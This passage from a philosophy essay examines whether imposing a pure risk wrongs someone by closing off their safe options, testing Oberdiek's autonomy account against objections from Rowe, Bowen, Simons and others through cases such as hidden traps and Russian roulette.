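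Rowe infers too quickly that a risk based on evidence must depend on what someone believes. Suppose Beth loaded the revolver at noon, forgot about it and is now certain that it is empty. Her credence that it will fire a bullet is zero, yet a reasonable person who had loaded it and took ordinary care to check would put the risk at one in six. Beth doesn't hold that estimate, and it may be that nobody does. Oberdiek can therefore deny that evidence-relative risk exists only in the mind of the person who imposes it.

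The denial does little to help him, because the bench is still as safe as it was before Beth came to the park. If the gunsmith who sold her the cartridges walked past, knowing they were blanks, he might well want to call the police, but he would have no reason to tell Adam to move. On the lake path, a hiker who knew all the facts would have warned Ana, and that was a large part of why the path seemed closed to her.

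### Twenty lottery balls

In Rowe's second case, unlike the first, the danger is real. Beth points a loaded gun at Adam and connects it to a lottery machine holding twenty balls. The gun fires if the machine draws number 13. Adam again knows nothing about this. If the machine draws a single ball, his chance of being shot is one in twenty, whatever anyone believes.

Rowe asks when this risk begins to harm Adam. It cannot be when Beth builds the machine, because there is no risk until she turns it on, or when a ball comes out, because by then the draw is settled. That leaves the moment when she presses the start button and the balls begin to tumble. But suppose a perfect predictor, who knows all the causes at work, sees that number 13 will not come out. Rowe argues that someone looking after Adam's interests who knew of this prediction would pay nothing to have the machine switched off, because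 to her it would be no different from an empty gun. If the risk were itself a harm, she ought to be willing to pay something to remove it. Rowe adds that if the risk harms Adam because real people cannot make perfect predictions, then the harm depends on what people know, which returns us to the first horn of his dilemma.

He aims the lottery case mainly at Finkelstein, who held that a risk must be objective to be a harm, but he adds that it would count equally against Oberdiek if Oberdiek adopted objective risk. In *What's Wrong with Risk?*, Parr and Slavny (2019) make a more general determinism objection, that an appeal to lost autonomy cannot explain why pure risks are wrong in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. They raise the same objection to the view that risks are harms. In such a world, it was settled which ball would come out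 before Beth pressed the button, and Rowe's predictor knows this fact without changing it.

Oberdiek made a similar point against Finkelstein. His exception for truly random processes would weaken the objection if Beth had wired her gun to one, but it helps little with the drunk driver, whose swerve depends on his reflexes, his tyres and the camber of the road. It would also be odd if we could not know whether the driver had wronged anyone until physicists had ruled out determinism.

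### The boy with the injured hip

A real English case, *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority*, raises the same difficulty. A thirteen-year-old boy injured his hip in a fall, and the hospital failed to diagnose the injury for five days. The joint deteriorated and left him permanently disabled. According to the medical evidence, 75% of patients with his injury would have deteriorated even with prompt treatment. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of full damages for the lost 25% chance, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award, but the House of Lords overturned it in 1987.

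Perry denies that depriving someone of a chance to avoid a bad physical outcome is in itself a harm, and he had drawn on *Hotson* in his 1995 essay *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility*. The fall had done a definite amount of damage to the boy's hip, so he already belonged either to the 75 or to the 25. The delay made no difference to him if he was one of the 75. If he was one of the 25, he lost a healthy hip because of it, and a quarter of the damages was much too little. Either way, he did not lose a 25% chance as some separate thing, because the percentage describes a group of patients and how little the doctors knew about him.

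Oberdiek can accept this argument about material harm, because he claims that a risk sets back a nonmaterial interest, not that it damages anyone's hip. That is a fair answer to Perry's conclusion, but the reasoning applies to options as easily as to hips. Suppose that 25 of every 100 paths in Ana's district have a trap on them, and that nobody knows which. Her lake path is closed if it has a trap, and she can walk it in perfect safety if it doesn't. Calling her interest nonmaterial doesn't explain how the proportion of trapped paths in the district could partly close hers.

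### Unacceptable on the evidence

Oberdiek could answer both Rowe and Perry by arguing that an option can be unacceptable without being dangerous in fact. Suppose an engineer finds cracks in a footbridge that give her good reason to think it has a one-in-six chance of collapsing under the next person to cross. The cracks are in fact superficial, and the bridge would hold. She would still be right to tell a walker not to cross. People have to judge what is acceptable by the evidence they have, and by that standard crossing is unacceptable. Adam's bench would be unacceptable in the same sense, whether or not there is a blank.

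The bridge example works because the walker can ask the engineer. Adam has nobody to ask, and on the evidence available to him the bench is a good place to sit. So the evidence that makes it unacceptable has to be Beth's, although the option is Adam's. His range of options then varies with what she could find out. Suppose the cartridge was a blank. The bench was acceptable if a second look would have shown her this, but not if the manufacturer had mislabeled the box and no inspection could have revealed the mistake. Adam and the bench are the same in both cases, so it is hard to believe that he has more control over his life in one than in the other.

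The reply also has an awkward result in the opposite case. Suppose someone buried a trap on the lake path a hundred years ago and left no trace that a careful person could find. The evidence gives no reason to avoid the path, so on this view it remains open to Ana, although the trap would break her leg. Oberdiek's original example was persuasive because the path was closed to her whether she knew it or not.

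Oberdiek's reason for dismissing the obvious answer raises another problem. He dismissed it because it implied that only the drunk driver's reasoning was at fault. But if the risk consists in what a reasonable driver would have estimated, it too seems to have more to do with how the driver ought to have reasoned than with the life of the woman on the pavement.

### Making the risk objective

The other response is to treat risk as objective but find a better account of objective probability than relative frequency. Stefánsson uses the philosopher Richard Bradley's account, in which the probability of an event is the degree of belief that a hypothetical ideal reasoner would have if she were as well informed about the relevant facts as possible. Stefánsson compares risk with temperature, which facts about the world fix whether or not anyone measures it, and which can make it unsafe for a woman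 to go running before she has looked at the thermometer. He thinks that Beth harms Adam as soon as she starts the lottery machine, as long as starting it creates a probability above zero that he will be shot. If a perfect predictor could be certain that number 13 would not come out, the risk would be zero on this account, and Rowe could not use the case as an example of harmless risk.

This answers Rowe's case, but it makes the amount of risk in the world depend on how much a reasoner could know. If a reasoner in a deterministic world could know everything, the best possible judgement about the empty chamber in Russian roulette is that it is empty, and every pure risk of that sort drops to zero. Stefánsson thinks that pure risks can be harmful even if determinism is true, so he needs some limit on what the ideal reasoner could know. Perhaps nobody could ever measure the balls precisely enough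 to predict the draw, but it isn't obvious why Adam's interests should depend on that.

An objective account handles traps better than lotteries, even if determinism is true. Ana's morning may have been fixed in advance, but it is still true that if she had gone to the lake, the trap would have broken her leg. If determinism meant that she could not have gone there in any sense, nobody would ever have more than one option, and neither Raz nor Oberdiek could say anything about autonomy. When a reliable trap harms nobody, that is only because nobody takes the dangerous option. In Russian roulette, the sleeper is already in front of the gun, and the position of the cylinder saves her. Once the cylinder has stopped at an empty chamber, no choice she could make at that moment would get her shot.

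The woman the drunk driver nearly hit was safe where she stood, but the car would have struck her if she had been half a metre nearer the road. For a second or two, that position was closed to her, whatever anyone's evidence was. So Oberdiek can identify a lost option without relying on probabilities, though the loss is much smaller than we might expect from a wrong as serious as drunk driving.

Objective risk is also a poor guide to action. Rowe points out that people typically cannot find out whether they are imposing an objective risk, or how large it is, which is the same practical defect that led Oberdiek to reject purely objective accounts. And if only objective risk can close an option, Beth closes none of Adam's options when she fires at him with a blank in the cylinder. Yet Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, observes that it can be wrong to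 impose a risk that exists only relative to someone's beliefs or evidence, and she thinks most people would agree even where the objective risk is zero.

Oberdiek could say that objective facts determine whether someone has lost an option, while a reasonable person's estimate determines whether an act is of a kind that can cause such a loss. Pulling the trigger of a gun that one has every reason to think is loaded is an act of that kind, so it would call for justification even if the cartridge turned out to be a blank. This is consistent with his modest claim that risking *can* reduce autonomy. But Adam would have no loss of his own to complain about. The obvious answer would also become available again, because firing what seems to be a loaded gun at a man is just as clearly an act of a kind that can kill him.

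## Whether anything is lost when no harm follows

Suppose the neighbour's trap works, so Ana's lake path really is closed. Suppose too that she has never liked the lake, spends the morning in the village as she had planned, and never learns of the trap. Oberdiek holds that she lost something that morning. A sceptic can agree that the path was closed and still ask how this was a loss for Ana, who did not want to use the path, did not know it was closed and came to no harm.

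### A locked room and a locked door

Locke's man, who is happy to stay in a room he does not know is locked, is in much the same position. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* explains, Locke calls his staying voluntary but not free because he thinks a person is free to stay only if she can stay if she wills to stay *and* can leave if she wills to leave. The man could not leave if he willed to.

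Some readers of Locke have objected that the man's will cannot be what keeps him in the room, since the lock would have kept him there anyway. One can reply, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that his staying has two causes, his will and the lock. This reply also shows that the lock would make a difference to his evening only if he tried the door.

Bowen rejects the autonomy account, but he gives a very clear example in support of it. In Two Doors, Chooser can go through door A or door B, and each door stands for something worth doing. Without telling her, Locker locks door B. Chooser goes through door A. Her choice was not autonomous under Raz's adequate-range condition, because only one door was open. If autonomy is also part of a person's wellbeing, Locker has harmed her. Before this example, Bowen suggests that even the skier who hoped for snow and then stayed at home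 may have benefited from having the option to ski.

Locke's example doesn't by itself show that a missing option is a harm. He is defining liberty, and his definition doesn't imply that the man's evening would have been better with the door unlocked. To reach that conclusion, Two Doors needs a premise about what autonomy requires and another about what makes a life go well, and philosophers have denied both.

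In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall assumes that autonomy is part of wellbeing and argues that it requires options. He borrows a distinction from Sen to describe someone who gets what she would have chosen, and gets it because she would have chosen it, but never has any say. An example would be a woman whose guardian knows her tastes perfectly and arranges her work, home and friendships to match. Her life suits her, but Wall thinks it lacks a kind of control that she could have only if she had options.

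The example is persuasive partly because it concerns a whole life. Wall holds that people realise autonomy over a lifetime or a large part of one, and a door that stays locked for an evening hardly matters on that scale. Bowen makes a related point by extending Two Doors so that behind door A, Chooser has to choose again, between A1 and A2, and nobody has interfered with either. Bowen counts this later choice as autonomous, since it is implausible that interference with one choice would make every later choice non-autonomous. So if Locker reduces Chooser's autonomy, he does so only in a single choice. Oberdiek can accept that, because he concludes only that imposing a risk requires justification, and even a small loss of autonomy might be enough to require it.

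### Choosing for one's own reasons

Someone who thinks that Chooser lost no autonomy can appeal to the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti. In *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998), she argues that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it *because* she has no acceptable alternative. She treats autonomy as something further, a capacity to reflect on one's desires and decide which of them to act on. On the account Bowen builds from these ideas, a person chooses autonomously only if the lack of an acceptable alternative is not why she makes the choice, and the choice fits her desires about which desires to act on.

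Chooser can meet both conditions. She believes both doors are open and takes door A because she prefers what lies behind it, so the lock on door B plays no part in her reasoning. If she had known door B was locked and had taken door A because of it, her choice would not have been autonomous. On this account, closing an option affects a person's autonomy only by affecting her reasons, and someone exposed to a pure risk never reasons about it.

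Bowen notes that *Frankfurt cases*, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, pose a problem for the adequate-range condition. In a typical case, a scientist has planted a device in a man's brain that would make him vote for a particular candidate if he showed any sign of wavering. The man votes for her of his own accord, and the device never switches on. He seems fully responsible for his vote, although he could not have voted for anyone else.

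These cases are about responsibility, though, and a person can be responsible for a choice without having had much say over her options. If the voter found out about the device, he would be outraged, but not because he thought it had changed his vote. Locke could describe him, like the man in the room, as acting voluntarily but without liberty.

Olsaretti and Raz may be answering different questions. Her conditions determine whether a choice is a person's own, while his are meant to determine how far a person's life is up to that person. Wall agrees that autonomy is partly psychological but denies that it is entirely so, citing Raz's man in the pit. That example doesn't count against Olsaretti, because the man knows that he has no alternatives and chooses accordingly. To distinguish the two views, we need a case in which someone loses an option without anyone noticing.

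Suppose a government secretly puts a woman on a list of citizens who may not leave the country. She has never wanted to travel and never applies for a passport. Under the conditions Bowen draws from Olsaretti, her decisions to stay are entirely her own. Yet it was not up to her whether she could leave, and if she found out, she would have grounds to object to more than the shock of the discovery. It is much less clear that her life had gone worse.

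Bowen takes no side on whether autonomy requires a range of options. He observes that anyone who denies this requirement cannot accept Oberdiek's explanation, and that an account of why risk is harmful is less attractive if it depends on a disputed theory of autonomy.

### After the danger has passed

In Jotwell, Sebok allows that a risk might affect a person's autonomy while it lasts, but asks what remains of that effect afterwards. In his example, you are eating dinner at home when, without your knowledge, he points a revolver at you with one bullet in its six chambers and pulls the trigger, and nothing happens. For a moment, your plans were more likely to fail. But they didn't fail, and Sebok says that now "your options return to where they were".

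Part of the answer is that a temporary loss is still a loss. The nurse whose licence lapsed for a week has it back, but she was not permitted to work that week. If someone unlocks Locke's door before the man tries it, he still could not have left at nine o'clock, when it was locked. Sebok also measures the loss by whether the person's plans fail, whereas Oberdiek measures it by what she could safely have done.

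Sebok's objection is more damaging as a point about the size of the loss. A minute-long headache is bad because it hurts. But when an option closes for a minute, and the person doesn't know and wouldn't have taken it, no part of her day feels worse. The closure can make her life worse only by slightly reducing her control over it as a whole. On Wall's view of autonomy, one pull of a trigger reduces that control by next to nothing, yet what Sebok does with the revolver seems far more serious.

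### Worse off by which measure?

Zhou calls it the dominant view that exposure to a risk is not in itself a harm, and Bowen agrees. He tests for harm by comparing a person's wellbeing with what it would otherwise have been. Ana would have walked to the village anyway, but that doesn't settle whether she was harmed, because the result depends on what wellbeing includes.

A *hedonist*, who thinks that wellbeing consists only of pleasure, can agree with Oberdiek that the trap reduced Ana's autonomy but deny that it harmed her, because her morning was just as pleasant as it would have been without the trap. Someone who thinks that wellbeing consists of getting what one wants for its own sake will agree with the hedonist, unless Ana wants open paths for their own sake. Otherwise, for Ana to be worse off, autonomy has to be good for people whatever they feel or want, as Wall assumes.

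*What it means for an event to harm* discusses a weaker test, on which an event harms a person if she would have been better off *in some respect* without it. An operation that saves a patient's life but leaves a scar harms her on this test, even though she is better off on the whole. According to hedonism, however, Ana is not worse off in any respect, so she is not harmed on this test either.

The same paper draws on the philosopher Ben Bradley's distinction between things that are harmful because of what they bring about, such as smoking, and things that are harmful in themselves, such as pain. Losing an option is usually harmful because of what it brings about. A closed road, for example, is bad because people arrive late or cannot get to work. But nothing bad follows from Ana's lost option, so if the loss is bad for her, it must be bad in itself. That is a strong claim to make about losing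 a walk she disliked. Maheshwari calls this sort of view the *Constitutive Claim*, that being at risk is itself a reduction in wellbeing. She rejects it and accepts only harms that follow from a risk, such as distress.

Oberdiek uses Feinberg's account of harm as a setback to interests, not Bowen's test. Stefánsson notes that Finkelstein and Rowe have adopted the same account. It suits Oberdiek better because an interest in having safe options can be set back even if the person's day goes on as before. But it doesn't avoid the dispute about wellbeing. Placani (2017) explains in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* that Feinberg takes a person's interests to be the things she has a stake in, and that these make up her wellbeing. The hedonist will deny that Ana has any stake in a walk she was never going to take.

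Oberdiek is in a stronger position against Perry, who holds that a harm has to set back a *core* interest. According to Placani, Perry argues that a risk sets back only a *derivative* interest, since people have an interest in avoiding the risk of injury only because they have an interest in avoiding injury. But his examples of core interests include "autonomy and freedom of movement" as well as life and health. If a risk reduces someone's autonomy, it sets back an interest that Perry himself counts as core.

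### Two electric shocks

Bowen also argues against any view on which risk is itself a harm. Suppose someone exposes Ivan to a 0.5 chance of an electric shock and Nora to a 0.25 chance of the same shock. If risk is harmful, a greater risk is presumably more harmful, so if neither of them gets the shock, Ivan has suffered more harm than Nora, which sounds reasonable. But if both of them get it, Ivan has still suffered more harm overall, because he has suffered the same shock and a greater risk. Bowen finds this second result implausible and calls it the *magnitude of harm problem*.

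Bowen counts the shock as 100 units of harm, and the risk as the probability of the shock multiplied by 100. Ivan's 50% chance then counts as 50 units and Nora's 25% chance as 25. If both get the shock, Ivan's total is 150 and Nora's is 125. Since people usually think that compensation should match the harm, Ivan could claim a fifth more than Nora for the same injury. A milder shock of 80 units would be as bad as Nora's for someone who had a 56.25% chance of getting it, because 80 plus 45 is also 125. Bowen thinks the result is stranger still when nobody is to blame. If lightning strikes two people, it is hard to believe that one suffers more merely because lightning was more likely to strike her.

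A defender might say that when we call Ivan and Nora equally harmed, we are thinking only of the shocks, not the risks. Bowen replies that we give the same answer when asked explicitly who has suffered more, all things considered.

Finkelstein saw a similar difficulty. According to Bowen, she answers that the harm of a risk is "absorbed into the loss in welfare" if the threatened harm occurs, so Ivan and Nora then suffer 100 each. Placani accepts this answer without Finkelstein's theory of preferences. She says a risk is like a seed, and the later injury is like the plant that grows from it. The plant includes the seed, so we should not count the two separately. She also wants to block a regress. If we counted risks separately, a person who breaks a limb might have suffered the break plus an infinite series of growing risks that led up to it.

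| | Ivan | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the shock | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Harm if no shock follows | 50 | 25 |
| Harm if the shock follows, adding risk and shock | 150 | 125 |
| Harm if the shock follows, with absorption | 100 | 100 |
| Difference the shock makes, with absorption | 50 | 75 |

Bowen cannot see what principle would explain why the harm of a risk lasts only if nothing worse happens. He also objects to the last row of the table. With absorption, the shock takes Ivan from 50 to 100 and Nora from 25 to 100, so it makes her worse off by 75 and him by 50. The same shock would be 50% worse for Nora only because she had been less likely to get it.

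Perhaps the risk *pre-empts* part of the shock. A gunman who kills someone whom another gunman was about to kill surely harms his victim, although the victim would have been no better off without him. Similarly, the shock could be a harm of 100 to both Ivan and Nora even though it makes more difference to one than to the other. Bowen replies that we would still need to know why a risk pre-empts any of the harm it threatens. Finkelstein could say that people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid harm, so the risk stops mattering once the harm has happened. But that suggests the risk never mattered for its own sake. Placani, who thinks that imposing some risks harms people by disrespecting them, could say that there is only one insult, whether or not an injury follows. But a greater risk is presumably a greater insult, so Ivan would have suffered a greater insult on top of the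 same shock.

Bowen's figures fit Finkelstein's account better than Oberdiek's because they make the harm of a risk a fraction of the harm it threatens. Oberdiek is concerned with lost options, which do not vary with a person's overall chance of getting hurt.

Oberdiek can also give a reason for absorption that Finkelstein cannot. If Ana steps in the trap, her broken leg prevents her from walking to the lake, but the trap had already taken away that option by making the walk unsafe, so the injury does not take it away again. Even the unequal differences in the last row seem natural when the loss is a loss of options, since confiscating a man's passport takes fewer options from him if he is already under house arrest.

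This solves only part of the problem. Suppose Ana lives with traps on four of her paths for a week before she breaks her leg, while another woman breaks hers in the only trap near her house. Their injuries are the same, but Ana had fewer safe options during the week before, and breaking her leg doesn't cancel that loss. Oberdiek would have to say that Ana has suffered somewhat more harm overall. That may not be absurd, but it is easier to believe that the neighbour did more *to* Ana than that her week was worse.

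### Wronged without being worse off

Bowen argues only that Ivan did not suffer more harm than Nora, and he allows that whoever endangered them may have wronged Ivan more. This suggests another way to understand Oberdiek. On the *harm reading*, imposing a risk on a person calls for justification because losing safe options makes her worse off. On the *wrong-only reading*, taking away her safe options can wrong her even if she is no worse off.

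Oberdiek's own wording favours the harm reading. In a phrase from the 2012 paper that Sebok quotes in Jotwell, he describes the effect of a pure risk as "a setback to a nonmaterial autonomy interest", which is a harm in Feinberg's sense. But his argument could do without the premises that lost autonomy is a harm and that harms call for justification. He could say directly that nobody may take away another person's safe options without a good enough reason.

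Wall mentions a common view of autonomy that would support this, but sets it aside because his subject is wellbeing. On that view, a doctor must respect a patient's autonomous refusal of life-sustaining treatment even if treatment would be much better for her. If he treats her anyway, he may benefit her, but he wrongs her by making a decision that was hers to make.

The wrong-only reading avoids several of the objections. Oberdiek can agree with a hedonist that Ana was no worse off. He also does not need to work out a total for Ivan and Nora, because a wrong is not a quantity of lost wellbeing that could be added to a shock. It also matters less that a person's options return when the danger has passed. If the government drops its secret travel ban after a month, it still wronged the woman on the list during that month.

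Olsaretti's view remains a difficulty for Oberdiek because, if Chooser's autonomy is intact, Locker cannot have wronged her by reducing it. Oberdiek would have to say that Locker wronged her by closing a door that was not his to close. That reply depends on the claim about authority and hardly at all on Raz's idea of an adequate range of options. If Rowe's interference objection succeeds, it also counts against both readings, because a risk that takes nothing away from anyone does not take away options. Rowe accepts that imposing a risk may still be wrong, but lost options would not be the reason.

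Feinberg might not have thought the difference between the two readings mattered much. According to Placani, he also used "harm" in a sense in which harming someone is much the same as wronging her. He thought that nearly all wrongs are to some extent harms, since even the most plausible exceptions usually invade the victim's interest in liberty. Placani gives the example of a broken promise that leaves the promisee better off. The promisee still suffers a setback, because she had an interest in being able to settle that part of her future. If this is all that Oberdiek means by harm, he can call Ana's loss a harm without claiming that her life went worse. But a court could not use this sense of harm to work out how much compensation Ana was due, and a bystander could not use it to work out how much force he could use to stop the neighbour.

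### What Griffin could accept

The wrong-only reading also has to meet a demand Oberdiek adopted from Griffin, that an act must affect someone's life to matter morally. On this reading there is an effect, since Ana had five safe walks and now has four. This differs from Kumar's view, on which the neighbour could wrong Ana whatever happened to her paths.

But Griffin wanted more than a change in the facts about a person. When a tall man walks into a room, the woman who was the tallest person there no longer is. That is a new fact about her, yet he does not need to justify coming in. Griffin cared about how people fare, and on the wrong-only reading Ana may fare no worse. Griffin could fairly complain that the effect Oberdiek has found on her life is not the kind he was asking for.

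Oberdiek could answer that an effect on someone can matter even if it doesn't leave them worse off. A doctor who overrides a patient's refusal may leave her better off, but few people would say he had done nothing to her. Whether Ana can walk safely to the lake is more like the patient's decision than like being the tallest person in a room, because it concerns what she can do with her own life.

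That answer is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about which matters other people may settle for Ana. Griffin would have to accept that judgement before he could see why closing the path wronged her, and that is nearly asking him to agree with Kumar. The harm reading would give him the kind of explanation he wanted, but only if Oberdiek could first convince him that losing a walk she did not want made Ana's life worse.

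## Whether lost options are what makes risking wrong

Even if Griffin concedes that Ana's life went slightly worse because of a trap on a path she never meant to take, that loss might not be why her neighbour should have left the path alone. Oberdiek holds that the moral significance of risking "resides in" an autonomy interest, which is a stronger claim than that risks often narrow people's options. If he is right, risks that close more options should generally be more serious wrongs, and it should be hard to object to a risk that closes none.

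Oberdiek's account can allow some exceptions. He already accepts that a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from a city dweller, and he needs only the claim that risking is the kind of act that can reduce autonomy. An exception is a problem for the account when the act is plainly and seriously wrong and the loss of options doesn't help explain why. Bowen and Simons have each offered several such cases.

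### Asleep in front of a gun

In Bowen's example, Shooter plays one round of Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate, Target. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, discusses a similar case and lists the signs that the person with the gun infringes a right. No amount of pleasure could justify the act, a bystander could use even extreme force to stop it, and the state could punish it severely. But Target is not choosing anything while she sleeps, and Bowen asks which valuable option Shooter takes from her.

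Oberdiek can reply that his options include ways of being as well as things to do, so being asleep in that bed is an option, and the gun made it unsafe. Bowen grants that Shooter may have interfered with Target's choice to go to sleep, but he doubts that this captures what was wrong with pulling the trigger. A comparison supports his doubt. If Shooter had locked the bedroom for the night and Target had slept on the sofa, she would have lost the same option more thoroughly, because she could not have slept in her bed at all. Yet locking the room would only have been a nuisance, while pulling the trigger is one of the worst things a housemate could do.

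The lock at least steers Target somewhere safe, while the gun leaves her able to take the unsafe option without warning. But this difference matters because she might die if she takes that option.

### The surgeon's mistakes

Simons, in Jotwell, describes a surgeon who operates carelessly and leaves a patient with a much greater risk of a sudden, fatal heart attack. Simons accepts that the patient has lost some safe options, since he can no longer exercise hard, smoke or eat enormous meals as safely as before. But he asks whether this loss is why the patient would be upset if he learned of the risk on his deathbed. The patient would more likely think of all the years in which he might have dropped dead.

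People's reactions are an imperfect guide here, since we tend to dwell on what is frightening. A keen climber might well talk about the climbs, but probably as times when he could have died rather than as outings that had been unavailable to him.

In a more extreme case, the surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside the patient. It could cause deadly bleeding at any time, and nothing the patient does will make this more likely. Simons allows that the sponge restricts the patient's autonomy in one sense, since he may die and then be unable to make any choices. But the sponge does not make any one choice more dangerous than another. Ana would have been safe from the trap as long as she stayed off the lake path, but the patient has no comparable way to avoid the danger.

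Oberdiek could reply that the sponge makes *every* option unsafe. Walking to the lake with a sponge in one's abdomen is more dangerous than walking there without one, and the same is true of staying at home. The patient would then have lost every safe option, which seems to be the greatest possible loss.

This reply creates a serious problem for the account. If an option closes whenever a person would be in danger while taking it, then saying that the patient has lost his safe options just means that he is in danger. The account was supposed to explain why putting someone in danger calls for justification, and redescribing the danger doesn't explain that. If, instead, an option closes only when choosing it would add to the danger, then losing safe options is more than being at risk, but the sponge closes none of the patient's options. This problem didn't appear in the trap case because Ana's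 danger depended entirely on where she walked.

### The loss of every later choice

A better reply on Oberdiek's behalf is that someone who dies loses every choice she would have gone on to make. So Shooter threatened Target's work, her friendships and whatever she might have done at sixty, as well as her night in a particular bed. Locking a bedroom threatens none of those other things, which would explain why the gun is so much worse. The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a related argument that doesn't rely on particular options. He says that people have less control over their lives, and so less autonomy, the more they depend on luck to avoid harm, as the man with the sponge does every day.

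Bowen answers with the longer version of Two Doors, in which Chooser goes through door A and then picks freely between A1 and A2. If she had tried the locked door B, she would never have reached a second choice. So Locker interfered with her first choice, but he only *risked* depriving her of a second one. Bowen thinks the same is true of Shooter, who risked depriving Target of all later choices. When Target wakes up, she still has those choices, and they are as autonomous as they would have been otherwise.

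The test of safety that Oberdiek needs for the trap supports the same conclusion. The lake path was dangerous because Ana would have got hurt if she had taken it. The gun made it uncertain whether Target would be alive to eat breakfast the next morning, but it did not make breakfast dangerous, because if she eats it, she must have survived the night.

But Bowen's argument doesn't address one difference between the cases. Locker left one route untouched, which Chooser took, while Shooter left Target no untouched option. Suppose that on Sunday evening Target could plan to visit her sister on Monday, go to work or stay at home. As of that evening, each plan had a one-in-six chance of ending with her death in the night. So in one sense all her plans were worse than she thought, whether or not the gun went off.

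But the danger was the same for every plan. Nothing Target could have decided about Monday would have made her safer, so she is in the position of the man with the sponge, if only for a second. Her plans were flawed because she might die before carrying them out. And if the mere chance of losing all one's options requires justification, even when one loses none of them, then something bad that never happens can count against an act. Oberdiek rejected the obvious answer because the threatened death never happened, so he could hardly rely on a threatened loss of options that never happened either.

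### A chair, a gun and a tripwire

In a footnote to his Jotwell review, Simons compares two ways someone might threaten you while you sit in a chair. They could fire a gun that will kill you only if you stay perfectly still, or set up a device that will kill you if you move at all. The gun forecloses only the option of staying still, while the device forecloses every other option. Oberdiek's account seems to imply that the device damages your autonomy much more and is therefore much more troubling morally. Simons calls this implausible if you intend to sit there for a while and the other person intends to kill you. The gun is then worse because it is much more likely to kill you.

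Suppose there is a 90% chance that you will sit still for the next minute. The gun, which kills you only if you sit still, then has a 90% chance of killing you, and the device, which kills you only if you move, has a 10% chance. Yet with the gun you could safely stand up, scratch your nose or reach for your tea, while with the device your only safe option is to sit still.

Oberdiek could weight options by their value instead of simply counting them, but sitting still for a minute is no more valuable than standing up. He could instead weight options by how likely the person is to take them. Sitting still would then count for 90% and everything else for 10%, making the gun nine times as bad as the device. That seems about right, but those figures are just the chances of your being killed, so the revised measure reproduces the answer it was meant to replace. It would also mean that the trap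 on the lake path took nothing from Ana if she was certain not to go there, and Oberdiek wanted to say that it did.

The device is not harmless. If you learned that for an hour any movement would have killed you, you would have a complaint even if you had been too absorbed in a book to stir. Like Locke's man in the locked room, you stayed willingly but could not have left. Lost options seem to explain that complaint well, but they don't explain why the gun gives you a more serious one.

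### Babies and other victims without autonomy

Bowen also objects that Oberdiek's account does not cover anyone who lacks autonomy. A newborn baby cannot plan a life or choose among worthwhile options, and neither can some people with severe cognitive disabilities or in the last stages of Alzheimer's disease. Bowen argues that even killing a baby would not reduce its autonomy, because it has none yet, but would deprive it of the opportunity to lead an autonomous life later. If someone plays Russian roulette on a baby and the chamber is empty, the baby keeps that opportunity. So on the autonomy account the baby has lost nothing, although the act is surely no better than what Shooter did.

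Feinberg's idea of an open future helps explain why it is wrong to impose some risks on children. Suppose a builder uses a material in a nursery that will make hard exercise dangerous for the child twenty years later. He narrows what she can safely do as an adult, even if she never takes up running. But roulette is over in a second, and the baby will grow up with every option she would have had anyway. The idea also doesn't help with risks to someone who will never be autonomous. The account leaves out animals as well, though Bowen points out that a kick harms his dog just as it would harm him.

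Oberdiek could widen his account by dropping Raz's ideal of being the author of one's own life and speaking only of options. A woman who cannot plan her life may still be able to choose between the garden and a chair by the window. Maheshwari describes a similar view, due to Maria Paola Ferretti, on which risks are wrong because they reduce a person's overall freedom, measured by the sets of actions she could perform together. Such a view might well extend to people who cannot plan their lives. But Oberdiek relies on Raz's ideal to explain why losing options matters. Without it, he would need another explanation of why it matters that the woman has one fewer safe place to sit. Even then, that loss would be a small part of what is wrong with pointing a gun at her.

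Oberdiek could also say that something other than lost options protects babies, and that it is wrong to play roulette over a cot because it would be terrible if the baby died. That is surely correct, but it would also be terrible if Target died. If this reason is enough for the baby, it is hard to see why it should stop being enough when the child grows up and has options to lose.

### What the risked act has to do with it

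The cases so far suggest that the wrong of risking a death depends on the wrong of causing one. Parr and Slavny generalize this into what they call the *separation objection*. If it is wrong to do something, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it, and this seems true whatever makes the act wrong. It is wrong to leave a friend's confidential letter on a café table, even if nobody reads it, because it is wrong to betray a confidence. It is also wrong to store fireworks next to the only copy of a medieval chronicle, even if nobody would ever have consulted the chronicle. In each case, whatever would make the act wrong seems to help explain why it is wrong to risk it. Parr and Slavny object that both the autonomy account and the view that a risk is itself a harm leave out this connection.

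In her 2024 paper, Maheshwari names the two approaches. *Unificationists* explain the wrong of risking by the wrong of what the person risks doing. *Isolationists* explain it by something else, such as a loss of autonomy, an insult to the victim's dignity or a kind of domination. Oberdiek suggested the word "isolationism" to her, and it fits his account, since he set out to "prescind as much as possible from the material harm" that a risk threatens.

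Maheshwari adds that, other things being equal, the worse it would be to do something, the worse it is to risk doing it, and she finds it hard to think of an exception. Oberdiek can account for some of this. Whether a path is safe depends on what might happen to someone who takes it, so a trap that would kill Ana makes the lake path less acceptable than a trap that would scratch her ankle. But on his view the severity of a harm matters only insofar as it affects someone's options. His account therefore still gives too little weight to a deadly risk that affects few options, as with the sleeper or the gun in the chair case.

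Oberdiek could also limit his account to the risk of harm to people, which is his subject, and leave out letters and manuscripts. That is a fair response to the examples. But we would then need quite different explanations for the fireworks next to the chronicle and fireworks next to a sleeping child, when the fault looks much the same.

### Passing the buck

Parr and Slavny instead propose a *buck-passing account*, which explains the wrong of imposing a risk by whatever facts would make the risked act wrong. Suppose it would be wrong for Shooter to kill Target because the killing would end a life worth living, violate a right and bring grief to a family. On their account, it is wrong for Shooter to risk killing Target because she makes those facts more likely to obtain.

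This account easily handles the cases that troubled Oberdiek. Shooter raises the probability of a wrongful death whether Target is asleep or awake, an adult or a baby. So does the surgeon who forgets the sponge, although the sponge does not affect any of the patient's choices. In the chair case, the gun raises the probability of your death by far more than the device does. If the relevant probability is a reasonable person's estimate, the account also covers Beth when she fires what she has every reason to think is a live round.

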